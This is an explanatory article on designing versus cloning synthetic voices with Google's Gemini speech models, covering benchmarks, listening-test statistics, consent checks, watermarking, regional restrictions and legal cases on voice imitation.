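When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS in April, Meshram and Gubin quoted an Elo score of 1,211 from a different arena, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The model's English score on Voice Arena is only 1,051, but the two scores can't be compared directly because Elo has no fixed zero point and each arena has its own competitors, scripts and voters. Within the Artificial Analysis arena, *Octave TTS Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* gives Hume's Octave a score of 1,038. Google's page for the 3.8 models has no Artificial Analysis score.

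Voters at Artificial Analysis choose the "better" recording without being told what "better" means. Podonos' *Natural ≠ Preferred* argues that this mixes up naturalness, expressiveness and personal taste. Podonos sells its own evaluations, so it has an interest in finding fault, but another blind test supports the argument. That test, VOICE-H, is run by the user-research company Askable and includes recordings of real people. In September the human recording came fifth in English, seventh in French and sixth in Spanish. Listeners can evidently prefer a synthetic voice to a real one, so a high preference score doesn't prove that a voice sounds human.

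Askable's rankings also change with the language. ElevenLabs v3 came first in French but seventh in English and eighth in Spanish. Listeners also seem to favor the recording on the right, which won 53.9% of the votes that weren't ties in Askable's 15,217 English comparisons. That advantage is about as large as the expected preference for Flash-Lite over Flash TTS, so a careful test has to swap the sides at random.

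### Why a single ranking can mislead

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which Hume published in July 2026, is the most detailed of these studies. The researchers tested 31 TTS configurations, including three older Gemini models, on 496 prompts in seven areas. They generated each prompt three times with each suitable system and had at least three people judge every recording without knowing which system had produced it. They collected 785,679 ratings, mostly on a five-point scale.

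To test speaker identity, the researchers had each system speak neutrally and then in a more extreme way, such as whispering, shouting or switching suddenly from one emotion to another. Raters judged whether the two recordings sounded like the same person. These vocal extremes altered the speaker's apparent identity more than difficult words did.

No system reached the top five in all seven areas. These were some of the leaders:

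| Area | Highest score | Gemini models in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and fit to a role | Gemini 3.1 Flash, 3.97 | 3 |
| Expressiveness | Gemini 3.1 Flash, 3.64 | 3 |
| Reliability (reading codes, data and drug names) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.89 | 3 |
| Speaker identity | Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5, 3.53 | 0 |
| Steadiness in long recordings | Kokoro-82M, 3.54 | 0 |

Ayllon and colleagues conclude that naturalness, expressiveness, stability of identity and reliability are largely independent, so a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

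The results support treating these qualities as separate more for some pairs than for others. The Gemini models did well at expressiveness but missed the top five for speaker identity, so a system seems able to do well on one without the other. But all three Gemini models were in the top five for both expressiveness and reliability. If those two qualities were unrelated, the two lists would share fewer than one system on average (5 × 5 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.8). This overlap is a reason for caution about treating them as separate, though it could be a peculiarity of Google's models, since three versions from one company aren't independent evidence.

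Kokoro-82M, a small open-source model, ranks 28th on Hume's overall leaderboard, but it came first for steadiness in long recordings and third for speaker identity. A publisher choosing a model for a long, plainly read audiobook could miss it by looking only at the overall ranking. Steadiness alone isn't enough reason to choose it, though. The researchers noticed that some systems keep a voice steady by barely attempting the laugh or scream in the script.

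The three Gemini models in the study are older than Gemini 3.8, so their weak results for speaker identity may not apply to it. Google says the new models are much steadier in long recordings, but its product page has no separate score for this, so the producer has to test the voice itself in a long recording.

### Why a program makes a poor judge

Researchers often use an AI model to judge whether a voice matches its description, and the engineer's voice could be tested the same way. *InstructTTSEval* (2025), for example, uses Gemini to judge how well speech models follow detailed acoustic instructions, general descriptions of style and role-play prompts. But if Gemini's speech model is wrong about what "Glaswegian" means, a Gemini judge might be wrong in the same way.

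Ayllon and colleagues compared seven such judges with human listeners. The judges did fairly well when they had a definite answer to check, such as the right pronunciation of a word. For expressiveness, their average correlation with human ratings was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers left out the tests in which the words or instructions revealed the emotion. The judges were especially poor at deciding whether two recordings had the same speaker.

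### A listening test for one voice

A benchmark score averages results over many descriptions, while the producer needs only one good voice and can choose it from several attempts. A small listening test is therefore more useful than a difference of a few points between companies' benchmark scores. The test should check whether the voice fits its description, whether each trait is right and whether the speaker stays the same.

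The listeners shouldn't include the producer, who knows what the voice is supposed to sound like. They should use headphones and answer separately, so that one confident person doesn't persuade the rest. For the accent, at least some should be from Glasgow or know the city well, because someone from Texas may accept any Scottish accent as Glaswegian.

#### Matching the voice to a description

Each listener hears the engineer and chooses which of two written descriptions the voice came from. The wrong description should be close to the right one. If the alternative is a teenage girl from Sydney, everyone will answer correctly and the producer will learn nothing. It is better to change one trait:

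- A man of about 70 with a natural **Glaswegian** accent and a low, slightly hoarse voice
- A man of about 70 with a natural **Edinburgh** accent and a low, slightly hoarse voice

The script must not reveal which description is correct. The audition passage about the Comet mentions the Clyde and has the speaker call himself an engineer, so a listener could guess from the words alone. A recipe or a weather forecast is safer. The producer should also put the correct description first for half the listeners and second for the rest.

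Suppose 20 people each make one choice and 15 are right. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance each time, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Counting those with 15 or more right answers gives:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 1,048,576 = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

Guessing would produce a result this good only about 2.1% of the time, so the listeners probably heard something Glaswegian in the voice. With 14 right answers, the chance of doing that well by guessing would be 5.8%, which is less convincing.

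With 15 right out of 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, so the calculation doesn't show how good the accent is. A small test can also miss a good voice. If listeners could identify the accent 75% of the time, they would get at least 15 out of 20 in only 62% of tests. With 40 listeners, the producer could ask for 27 right answers, which is about as hard to reach by guessing as 15 out of 20, and the same voice would pass 90% of the time.

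Asking 20 listeners once each is better than asking one friend 20 times. A friend who mistakes an Edinburgh accent for a Glasgow one will probably keep doing so, so the answers won't be independent. If only five people are available, each could judge four different voices from the podcast, but the result would then describe the cast as a whole, not any one voice.

Testing several voices makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the producer tests four voices and none has a recognisable accent, there is an 8% chance that at least one will reach 15 out of 20 (1 − 0.979⁴). The producer should test the winning voice on a second group of listeners before recording a whole series with it.

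#### Rating each trait

A voice can pass the matching test and still be wrong in some other way, so the producer also asks listeners about each trait separately, without showing them the description. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) used listener ratings in this way to compare what users requested with what listeners heard, including the speaker's age. The five systems they analysed tended to produce ordinary adult voices even when the instructions called for a child or an elderly person, so age is worth checking carefully.

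Here are some invented answers from eight listeners:

| Question | Requested | Answers | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old does the speaker sound? | About 70 | 58 on average | Design another voice |
| Where is the speaker from? | Glasgow | Glasgow (6), "Scotland" (2) | Keep |
| How hoarse is the voice, from 1 to 5? | Slightly, or about 2 | 2.3 on average | Keep |
| How fast is the speech, from 1 to 5? | Slow, or about 2 | 3.1 on average | Ask for slower speech in the style field |

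Open questions are better than leading ones. Listeners asked "Does he sound Glaswegian?" may say yes to be polite, while asking "Where is he from?" could reveal that half of them think he is Irish.

If the listeners' age guesses have a standard deviation of eight years, the average of eight guesses has a standard error of about three years (8 ÷ √8), so a gap of 12 years is too large to be chance. The listeners could still be the cause, because people often think older speakers are younger than they are. The producer can check by including a recording of a real 70-year-old. If the listeners guess that he is 60, the engineer's voice sounds only slightly too young.

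#### Checking that the speaker stays the same

For the last part, the producer generates clips with the engineer's voice ID on several days. Listeners hear two clips with different words and decide whether the same person is speaking.

Half the pairs should contain two different speakers. Otherwise a listener who always answers "same" will get everything right. Rejected candidates from the engineer's description make good decoys, since they are also older Scottish men with low voices. The producer should download the candidates' recordings before deleting the voices.

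Suppose the listeners judge ten pairs with the same voice ID and ten with a decoy. They answer "same" for nine of the first group and two of the second, and so get 17 of the 20 right. Listeners who were guessing would do at least that well only about once in 800 tests. If they had answered "same" for nine pairs in each group, their nine correct answers in the first group wouldn't show that they could tell the engineer's voice from the decoys.

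Some pairs should compare his calm voice with a shout or a whisper, since those are where he is most likely to sound like a different man. If only those pairs fail, the directions for the line are the likely cause, and the producer can try a shorter style first. If calm clips from different days also sound like different men, the saved voice is unreliable and the producer should choose another candidate.

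## How designing a voice differs from cloning a person

The podcast's retired engineer is invented, so the producer can judge his voice only against a written description. If the podcast needed a real narrator's voice, such as that of Moira, the Glaswegian woman in her sixties, a voice that fitted her description wouldn't be good enough, since her friends would notice that it wasn't hers. Voice cloning suits this job because it starts from a recording of her.

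| | Voice design | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A written description | 30 seconds of recorded speech and a spoken consent recording |
| Standard for judging the result | The description, which many voices could fit | One real speaker |
| Permission needed to create the voice | None from any individual | The speaker's |
| Storage | A saved voice ID | A saved voice ID or a temporary key |
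| Where Google offers it | No reported regional limits | Blocked in AI Studio in several countries and US states |
| Marks on the audio | SynthID | SynthID and C2PA credentials |

The engineer's final description has 47 words, while a 30-second recording at 24,000 samples a second has 720,000 samples. Much of the detail in the recording comes from the words, the room and the microphone, but some of it is the exact quality of Moira's vowels and the way her voice falls at the end of a sentence, which nobody could write down. However, a description can specify a voice that nobody has ever recorded.

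Designed and cloned voices work in much the same way once they exist. The model imitates reference audio, which the user supplies for a cloned voice and Google generates for a designed one.

Testing a clone is simpler in one respect because there is a right answer. The producer can play a real recording of Moira and a generated one, each with different words, to people who know her and ask whether the same person is speaking. As with the engineer, half the pairs should include someone else's voice. A clone fails if it doesn't sound like Moira, however pleasant it is, but the engineer's voice may still be usable even if it differs from what the producer imagined.

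### Google's cloning procedure

Willison quotes Google's requirement for the recording, which must be of "your voice or a voice you have the rights to use". Owning the rights to a recording isn't enough by itself, because the person in it also has to give spoken consent. Constantin describes the check that Google makes before it creates the voice. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The user supplies a 30-second sample of the person's speech, which becomes the reference audio.
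2. The user supplies a second recording, in which the owner of the voice gives consent aloud.
3. Google checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings.
4. If they match, Google creates the voice and returns a voice ID or a temporary key.

Users can do this in AI Studio, and developers can do it through the API by setting the voice type to "replicated".

Google wrote the consent statement for an earlier cloning product, Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, with a version for each supported language. In English, the speaker says "I am the owner of this voice" and agrees to let Google make a synthetic voice model from it. The wording for Gemini 3.8 may differ.

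Google's *Voice replication* describes two options, "persistent voice IDs or stateless client keys". With an ID, which is the default, Google stores the voice. With a key, the developer stores the key and sends it with each request. The key expires after seven days.

The key suits a short job, such as a two-day session to correct an audiobook, because nobody has to remember to delete the voice afterwards. It's a poor choice for a series that will run for months. Each use of a saved voice restarts its one-year storage period, so the voice can outlast a performer's one-year contract unless someone deletes it.

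### What the consent check establishes

Google doesn't explain in its text-to-speech guide how it compares the two recordings. Programs that verify speakers usually measure how closely the two speaker embeddings, here *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated voices. Two recordings of Moira won't reach 1, because she may have a cold in one or be in a different room. The developers must therefore choose a threshold, and any threshold will cause some mistakes. If a strict one rejected 1% of pairs from the same person, 100 in every 10,000 people would be unable to clone their own voices. A looser one would reject fewer of them but would more often accept recordings of two different people.

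A successful check is therefore good evidence, and much better evidence than a ticked box, that the person who gave consent is also the person in the reference audio. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes the same change. The company used to accept a name and an email address as consent. It now has the speaker read out a phrase that it issues, compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice to be cloned, and keeps the recording on file.

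The match doesn't show why Moira agreed. She might have read the statement because her employer made it a condition of keeping her job, or because she thought the clone was for a single training video. In either case, both recordings would be hers and would match just as well as if she had agreed freely.

The match also doesn't limit how the voice is used later. A saved voice ID works with any script, so a publisher that cloned a narrator for one novel could later use the same ID for an advertisement. The Chirp 3 statement covers the creation of a voice model but doesn't mention scripts, payment or an end date. A performer needs a written contract for those, and it should also specify who controls the Google project that holds the voice and who has to delete the voice.

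Some of these uses could break Google's rules or the law even after a successful check. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google forbids deception, fraud and the use of other people's biometric data without legally required consent. These rules apply to how people use a voice, which Google can't verify when it creates the clone.

Requiring spoken consent also seems to exclude some people whom a producer might have good reasons to clone. A dead actor's estate may own hundreds of hours of recordings but have no consent statement from him. Synthetic voices raise a related problem because they have no living owner to ask. In October 2026, a user on Google's developer forum asked whether a licensed synthetic voice could serve as reference audio for cloning. The first step would be to check whether the licence allows it.

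### Where cloning is unavailable

Keverenge reports that Google blocks cloning in AI Studio in several regions, including the UK, India, Texas, Illinois and the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Loupia also reports that Google left Europe out.

Switzerland's status is less certain. It isn't in the European Economic Area, and Keverenge's list doesn't include it, but that list only gives examples. "Europe" in Loupia's report could include Switzerland or could mean only the EU. Swiss users should check in AI Studio before planning a project around a cloned voice.

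Google's text-to-speech guide describes cloning through both AI Studio and the API without mentioning regional limits on either. Keverenge's report concerns AI Studio, so it isn't clear whether the API has the same restrictions. A company in one of the named regions would be safer checking with Google first, since the guide's omission doesn't mean cloning is allowed there.

Neither the guide nor the two press reports mention a regional limit on voice design, so a producer in Glasgow can apparently design the engineer's voice in AI Studio, but can't clone Moira's there.

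### Biometric privacy laws

Biometric privacy law probably explains the blocks, at least in Illinois and Texas, though neither Keverenge nor Google's guide gives a reason. Both states protect voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. A speaker embedding could count as one. Google may need such measurements to check consent as well as to copy the voice, so the consent check might itself bring cloning under these laws.

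Illinois has the stricter law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting their biometric data and for how long, and must obtain a written release. Since 2024 people can sign the release electronically, and the law's definition of an electronic signature includes a sound. A spoken statement might therefore count as a signature, but the company would still have to give written notice.

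People in Illinois can sue without waiting for the state to act. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A company that cloned the voices of 10,000 residents without the right paperwork could owe between $10 million and $50 million.

Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed against Google on 11 May, lists two earlier settlements in Illinois. Google paid about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos and, in October 2025, $8.75 million over claims that it had built voice and face models from schoolchildren without notice or consent. The complaint accuses Google of again failing to give notice or obtain a release. These are one side's allegations, and a settlement doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

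Texas also requires notice and consent, but only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Loevy & Loevy reports that Google paid Texas $1.375 billion in November 2025. That settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing, so the figure overstates what the biometric claims cost. The settlement would still give Google's lawyers a reason to be careful about a voice product in Texas.

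In the European Economic Area, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a voice recording of an identifiable person as personal data. Article 9 adds stricter rules for biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely. Companies usually satisfy these rules by getting explicit consent, which must be freely given, specific and informed, and which the person can withdraw. A match between two recordings can't show that consent met those conditions, although a separate form or contract might. The UK has kept almost the same rules.

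India fits this explanation less well. Its 2023 data protection act requires consent for many uses of personal data but has no special category for biometrics. But Indian courts have protected well-known singers and actors against AI copies of their voices, so Google may have had other legal risks in mind there.

The existence of a biometric law isn't enough to predict that a region will be blocked. ConductAtlas' *Audio Input Data Collection* lists California's privacy act alongside BIPA and Article 9 as a law that may apply to voice recordings, but Keverenge doesn't name California among the blocked regions. This may be because California generally lets people limit the use of sensitive data instead of requiring a written release in advance.

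According to lidge-jun's *Custom Voices*, an unofficial guide to what appears to be xAI's speech service, that service also excludes Illinois and offers cloning only in the rest of the United States. The shared exclusion makes the legal explanation more convincing for Illinois but is little evidence about the other regions.

These laws affect voice design much less directly. The user supplies no recording of a person, so Google has no speaker to verify and no individual's voice to measure when it creates the engineer's voice. The recordings Google used to train the model raise separate legal issues, which apply equally to preset voices.

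### SynthID and C2PA credentials

Constantin reports that Google puts a SynthID watermark in all speech from its Gemini audio models, whether the voice is preset, designed or cloned. SynthID is a pattern in the sound that people can't hear but a detector can find. Google DeepMind described the method when it introduced SynthID for music in 2023. The system converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment, then adds the pattern and converts the result back into sound.

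Cloned voices also carry C2PA credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. To make a credential, a company computes a hash, a short code that depends on every part of the file's contents. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and a statement of where the file came from. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and compute the hash again. If someone has changed the audio, the new hash won't match the signed one.

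A credential can hold much more information than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. It is normally extra data attached to the file, and many programs and websites discard it when they convert or compress a recording. A podcast episode assembled from 80 recordings is unlikely to keep the credentials of each one. A producer who wants listeners to know that Moira's voice is a clone should tell them in the episode or its notes.

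SynthID survives ordinary handling better because the watermark is part of the sound. In 2023 Google DeepMind said that listeners couldn't hear it and that a detector could still find it after added noise, MP3 compression or a change of speed. Those claims come from the developer and describe an earlier version.

Independent research on other audio watermarks is less encouraging. *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine systems with public code against 22 types of distortion, and none survived them all. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer et al., 2025) tested four systems and found that neural codecs caused the most trouble, even for watermarks whose developers had prepared them for such compression. When a neural codec rebuilds the sound, it can easily leave out an inaudible pattern.

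Neither result is a measurement of SynthID in Gemini 3.8, which could be better or worse than the systems in these tests. They are a good reason not to treat a missing watermark as proof that a recording is human. Suppose a radio station receives 1,000 clips, of which 200 are synthetic, but only 50 come from models that use SynthID. If the detector finds 45 of those 50 and raises no false alarms, 955 clips remain, and 155 of them are still synthetic:

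155 ÷ 955 ≈ 16%

The station can be confident that the 45 clips with a SynthID watermark contain AI-generated sound, but the watermark alone doesn't show whether the voice is a preset, an invention like the engineer or a copy of Moira. An intact C2PA credential could help identify which it is, but it wouldn't prove that Moira approved of the words.

### When cloning is the right tool

Cloning makes sense when the listener has to hear one particular person. For example, a publisher might notice a wrong date in an audiobook after the narrator has finished recording. With her agreement, the publisher can generate the corrected sentence in her voice. A designed voice wouldn't work, because listeners would hear a different person read that sentence.

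#### A performer licensing their own voice

A performer could also license a clone for whole projects and be paid without recording every line. Moira might let a museum use her voice for exhibition notices that change over time, charging a fixed monthly fee and banning political or advertising scripts. She would have the most control if she kept the voice in her own Google project and delivered finished audio. If the museum held the voice ID, she would have to trust it to respect the ban and delete the voice when the licence ended.

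A museum that wants to clone a speaker's voice would need to negotiate a licence fee with her. Generating the speech costs so little that a fee charged per hour of audio would mostly pay for her voice, with very little going to computing. A museum that doesn't need a particular person's voice could avoid the negotiation by designing a voice instead.

#### Dubbing

In dubbing, a clone can let an actor keep a recognisable voice in a language they don't speak. Google Cloud's Chirp 3 can use a voice cloned in American English to speak German, French, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. Google's Gemini 3.8 guide has no similar list for clones, so a studio should test each language with a native speaker. The clone might keep the actor's timbre but have an unwanted accent.

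The Gemini TTS models accept only text, so the original performance doesn't carry over and the studio has to direct each line again in the style field. Matching the original timing is even harder. If an actor speaks a line in 3 seconds and the German translation takes 3.6 at the same pace, the new speech has to be 20% faster to fit. Chirp 3 lets users set the speed from a quarter to twice the normal rate. Gemini 3.8 controls speed only through directions such as "speaking rapidly", so shortening the translation may work better.

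The actor should give separate consent for each language and each production. An actor who agrees to be dubbed into Spanish for one film may not want the studio to use the same clone in a sequel they turned down.

#### A person who is losing their speech

Cloning may matter most to people with an illness such as motor neurone disease, which can gradually take away their speech. Many eventually type what they want to say and have a device read it aloud. Google Cloud mentioned users of these devices as an audience for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, but that model had only ready-made voices. With a clone, a father could keep reading bedtime stories to his children in a voice they know.

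He should make the recordings early. The procedure requires spoken consent as well as reference audio, and he may not be able to record the statement a year after his diagnosis. If illness has already changed his speech, the check might also fail to match a new consent recording to an old home video. The reference should be a clean recording of his ordinary speaking voice, and he should keep the original files outside Google's servers.

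A saved voice ID is better for him than a key that expires after a week, but if he prepares the clone long before he needs it, someone has to use it now and then so Google doesn't delete it. The TTS models also run on Google's computers, so he would need another voice when he has no internet connection.

Because of the regional blocks, a patient in Britain or Illinois may be unable to clone their own voice in AI Studio, even if they are willing to give any form of consent. They could look for a specialist voice-banking service, which uses a person's stored recordings to build a synthetic voice for later. Voice design is a weaker substitute, because even if relatives helped choose the closest of several designed voices, the children would probably still hear someone else reading the story.

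## When a designed voice resembles a real person

A voice designed from a written description can still sound like a real person. Suppose a listener asks the podcast's producer how they persuaded the listener's uncle to narrate the history of steamships, but the producer has never met him. The engineer's voice came from a text prompt, so Google had no recording to check and nobody to ask for consent.

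A designed voice will almost certainly resemble some real people's voices. Suppose 25,000 men in Glasgow are about the engineer's age and one in 1,000 of them sounds enough like him to fool a friend. If each of those 25 men has 200 friends and relatives who know his voice, and one Glaswegian in 65 hears the podcast, about 77 listeners will think they recognise the narrator (25 × 200 ÷ 65). These figures are invented, but even with much lower ones, a listener would occasionally write in to say the narrator sounds like a relative.

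A user can also try to imitate a known person's voice. The prompt can name the person, as in "Sounds like Bette Midler", or only suggest them, as in "A husky American actress playing an affectionate computer", which would make many people think of Scarlett Johansson in the film *Her*. Whether either prompt works depends on what the model learned to associate with those words.

The model may also produce a voice close to that of someone whose recordings helped train it. This seems most likely with rare combinations of traits such as Moira's, where the model might approximate the voice of the one speaker in the data who had them all. Users have no practical way to check this because Google doesn't publish a list of the speakers.

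All of these voices could sound equally like the real person, but they differ in the evidence of how the resemblance came about, which can matter a great deal in court.

### Google's rules on imitation

Google has not published a rule specifically about designing a voice that resembles a real person. It advises developers to keep names out of the style field, but only because names can make the voice less stable. Google DeepMind mentions a consent-based process for copying voices but not for designing them.

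Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) still applies to designed voices. It bans impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A chance resemblance to a real person wouldn't break that rule, because the producer isn't trying to deceive anyone. An openly labelled imitation of a politician in a comedy sketch probably wouldn't either. Google separately bans violating other people's rights, so a label doesn't excuse an imitation that is unlawful for another reason. Google also says it may make exceptions for artistic, educational and documentary work.

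Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) makes users responsible for what they generate and for how anyone they share it with uses it. If the producer gives a sponsor recordings of the engineer, and the sponsor passes them off as a famous actor's, the producer may be responsible under Google's terms. Google also reserves the right to generate the same or similar content for other customers. The terms don't mention voices or likenesses.

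Google says its services include safety features to block content that breaks its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and the policy also says that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse. But Google doesn't describe a filter for voice descriptions in the guide, the terms or the policy. A request for "Bette Midler" might fail, or the model might ignore the name or try to imitate her. Even a good filter for names would miss a description that names no one, such as the affectionate computer.

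Before a user saves a designed voice, Fish Audio, a competitor, asks them to confirm that it doesn't impersonate a real, identifiable person. This confirmation relies on the user's word, and an honest user could be wrong, but it prompts them to think about the problem.

Someone who hears their voice in a stranger's podcast may also struggle to find the right complaint form. Google takes complaints from people whose likeness another user has generated without their consent, but only about images and videos made with the Gemini app. It may need to extend this process to voices if it launches the "Create a voice" feature that Keverenge and AssembleDebug found in development, since the assistant reaches many more people than the API.

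### Midler v. Ford

In the best-known American case on imitated voices, the imitator was a human singer. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. After her agent refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for about ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record.

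Midler sued and lost in the trial court. In 1988 a federal appeals court revived her case, and a jury later awarded her $400,000. The agency had permission to use the song, and the appeals court accepted that copyright doesn't protect a voice as such. It also found that California's statute on the use of a person's voice didn't help her, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But the court held that under California's common law, the rules judges develop case by case, a company commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

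That reasoning could easily cover a voice made from words alone. The agency instructed a singer to imitate Midler rather than feeding a recording of her into a machine, and typing a similar instruction into Gemini is hard to distinguish from that. The saved description would also be useful evidence for the plaintiff. The rule would be little help to the uncle, though, because he isn't famous and nobody set out to imitate him.

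### The dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" voice

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of its ChatGPT assistant, which spoke in a voice called Sky. The voice reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson's character in the film *Her*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" that day.

A week later Johansson said in a statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the assistant and that she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI released the system before they could talk. She called the voice "eerily similar" to hers and said her lawyers had written to ask how OpenAI made it.

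OpenAI withdrew Sky and denied imitating Johansson. The company said it had cast another professional actress before Altman approached Johansson, and that the actress had used her natural speaking voice. It declined to name her, citing her privacy. *The Washington Post* reported on casting documents and recordings that supported this account. The actress's agent told the newspaper that nobody had mentioned Johansson or *Her* during the work.

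NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how similar the two voices were. The researchers compared Sky with about 600 actresses and found that Johansson's voice was closer to it than 98% of the others. That is a strong resemblance, but about a dozen actresses were at least as close, and the researchers said that Sky was often more like Anne Hathaway or Keri Russell. They also measured differences, such as Sky's slightly higher pitch.

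The dispute never produced a court ruling. The casting records are good evidence that OpenAI didn't hire an actress to replace Johansson after she refused. They don't establish why the company preferred that actress's voice, and Altman's post made it easy to suspect that OpenAI welcomed the resemblance. It also isn't clear what should happen when an actress's natural voice resembles a more famous one, because a rule that protected Johansson too broadly would stop the other actress from working.

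A designed voice would have weakened OpenAI's position in one respect. OpenAI could not have pointed to a second actress, so its defence would have depended largely on the written description.

### Newer laws and rulings

#### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security Act in March 2024, and it took effect that July. It protects any individual's voice, famous or not. "Voice" includes a simulation that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular person.

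This wording seems to cover a voice made from a description, since it concerns how the voice sounds and not how it was made. But a publisher is liable only if it knows that the person hasn't authorised the use. A producer who has never heard of the uncle has a good defence at first, but a weaker one if the podcast continues unchanged after a convincing complaint. The Act also covers tools whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Gemini probably isn't such a tool, because it has many ordinary uses.

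#### Lehrman v. Lovo

Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients assured them that the recordings were only for research or internal tests. According to their complaint, the clients worked for Lovo, a company that then sold synthetic versions of the actors' voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

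In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let part of their case against Lovo proceed. He allowed claims for breach of contract and claims under the state's consumer protection law and its civil rights law, which bars using a person's voice for trade without written consent. He dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish what Lovo had done.

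The case concerns clones, so it has little direct bearing on voices designed from text prompts, but the copyright part is still informative. American copyright law lets people make a new recording that imitates the sounds in an old one, and the judge applied that principle to newly generated speech. A designed voice therefore shouldn't infringe the copyright in an actor's recordings merely by sounding like the actor. Whether a company may copy those recordings to train the model is a separate question.

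#### The NO FAKES Act

Members of both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in the US Congress in April 2025. The bill would create a national right over digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance that others can readily identify. As in Tennessee, a voice generated from a description alone could count as a replica, but people would generally be liable only if they knew the material was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out.

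The bill hadn't passed either chamber by early 2026. If it isn't law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

#### Outside the United States

A German ruling comes closer to the uncle's situation. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German, for using an AI voice like Lehmann's in two videos. The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice from a software provider. The court found that this didn't excuse him, because viewers would associate the voice with Lehmann. But Lehmann is famous in Germany, so an unknown man might find it harder to show that listeners recognised him.

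UK law gives people no general right in their own voice. A well-known Scottish actor could sue the Glasgow producer for passing off, but the uncle probably couldn't. The actor would need to show that people were misled into thinking the actor had taken part in or endorsed the podcast.

### Voice actors' objections

One of the clearest disputes was over "Iona", the new synthetic announcer of the Scottish train operator ScotRail. In May 2025 the voice-over artist Gayanne Potter said that the voice came from recordings she had made for the speech company ReadSpeaker in 2021, and that she hadn't understood they could be used on trains. ReadSpeaker replied that it had a contract with her and had addressed her concerns. ScotRail later said it would replace the voice.

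Consent to one recording session clearly didn't settle the matter for Potter. American performers have tried to address such problems through collective bargaining. Video game actors in the union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and approved a new agreement a year later with about 95% of the vote. The agreement requires employers to get consent for digital replicas and disclose how they will use them, and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike.

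These protections work best when a performer is recognisable. If a studio designs voices for 20 ship's engineers from descriptions, it may hire none of the union's members even if it doesn't copy any of them. SAG-AFTRA has also objected to this kind of replacement. When the producers of "Tilly Norwood", a computer-generated actress, promoted her in September 2025, the union said she relied on the work of countless performers who had not given permission or been paid. The union was discussing a screen character, but its argument applies equally to a voice.

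Even an authorised voice can draw objections. In May 2025 *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who could talk to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, with the agreement of Jones's family. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint. The union accepted that families can license a voice, but said the employer should have bargained with it before replacing work that its members do.

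Developers mostly reply that they pay for licensed voices and that the technology gives performers more ways to earn. Google DeepMind presents "scaling voice talent" as one use of cloning. Some performers agree. In November 2025, Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey announced deals with ElevenLabs, and Caine said the aim was to amplify voices, not replace them. McConaughey, also an investor in the company, uses his synthetic voice for a Spanish edition of his newsletter.

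Those deals are evidence that licensing can suit a performer, but Caine's experience is a poor guide to a little-known narrator's prospects. Customers pay for his voice because they know whose it is. Someone who only needs "an older man from London" can design that voice and pay no royalty. Consent rules don't solve that problem. Paying speakers for training recordings might help, though it would be hard to work out how much any one speaker contributed to a particular voice.

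### Avoiding and handling a resemblance

The simplest precaution is to describe traits instead of people. "Low, slightly hoarse, about 70, from Glasgow" leaves the model many possible voices. A celebrity's name, a film role or a famous catchphrase points to one person and creates a record of the attempt. References to that person in messages between colleagues or in publicity also create a record, as Altman's one-word post showed.

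The producer should then ask people who haven't seen the description, "Does this voice remind you of anyone?" The script should be neutral, as in the matching test, because a line about shaken martinis would make any Scottish voice sound more like Sean Connery.

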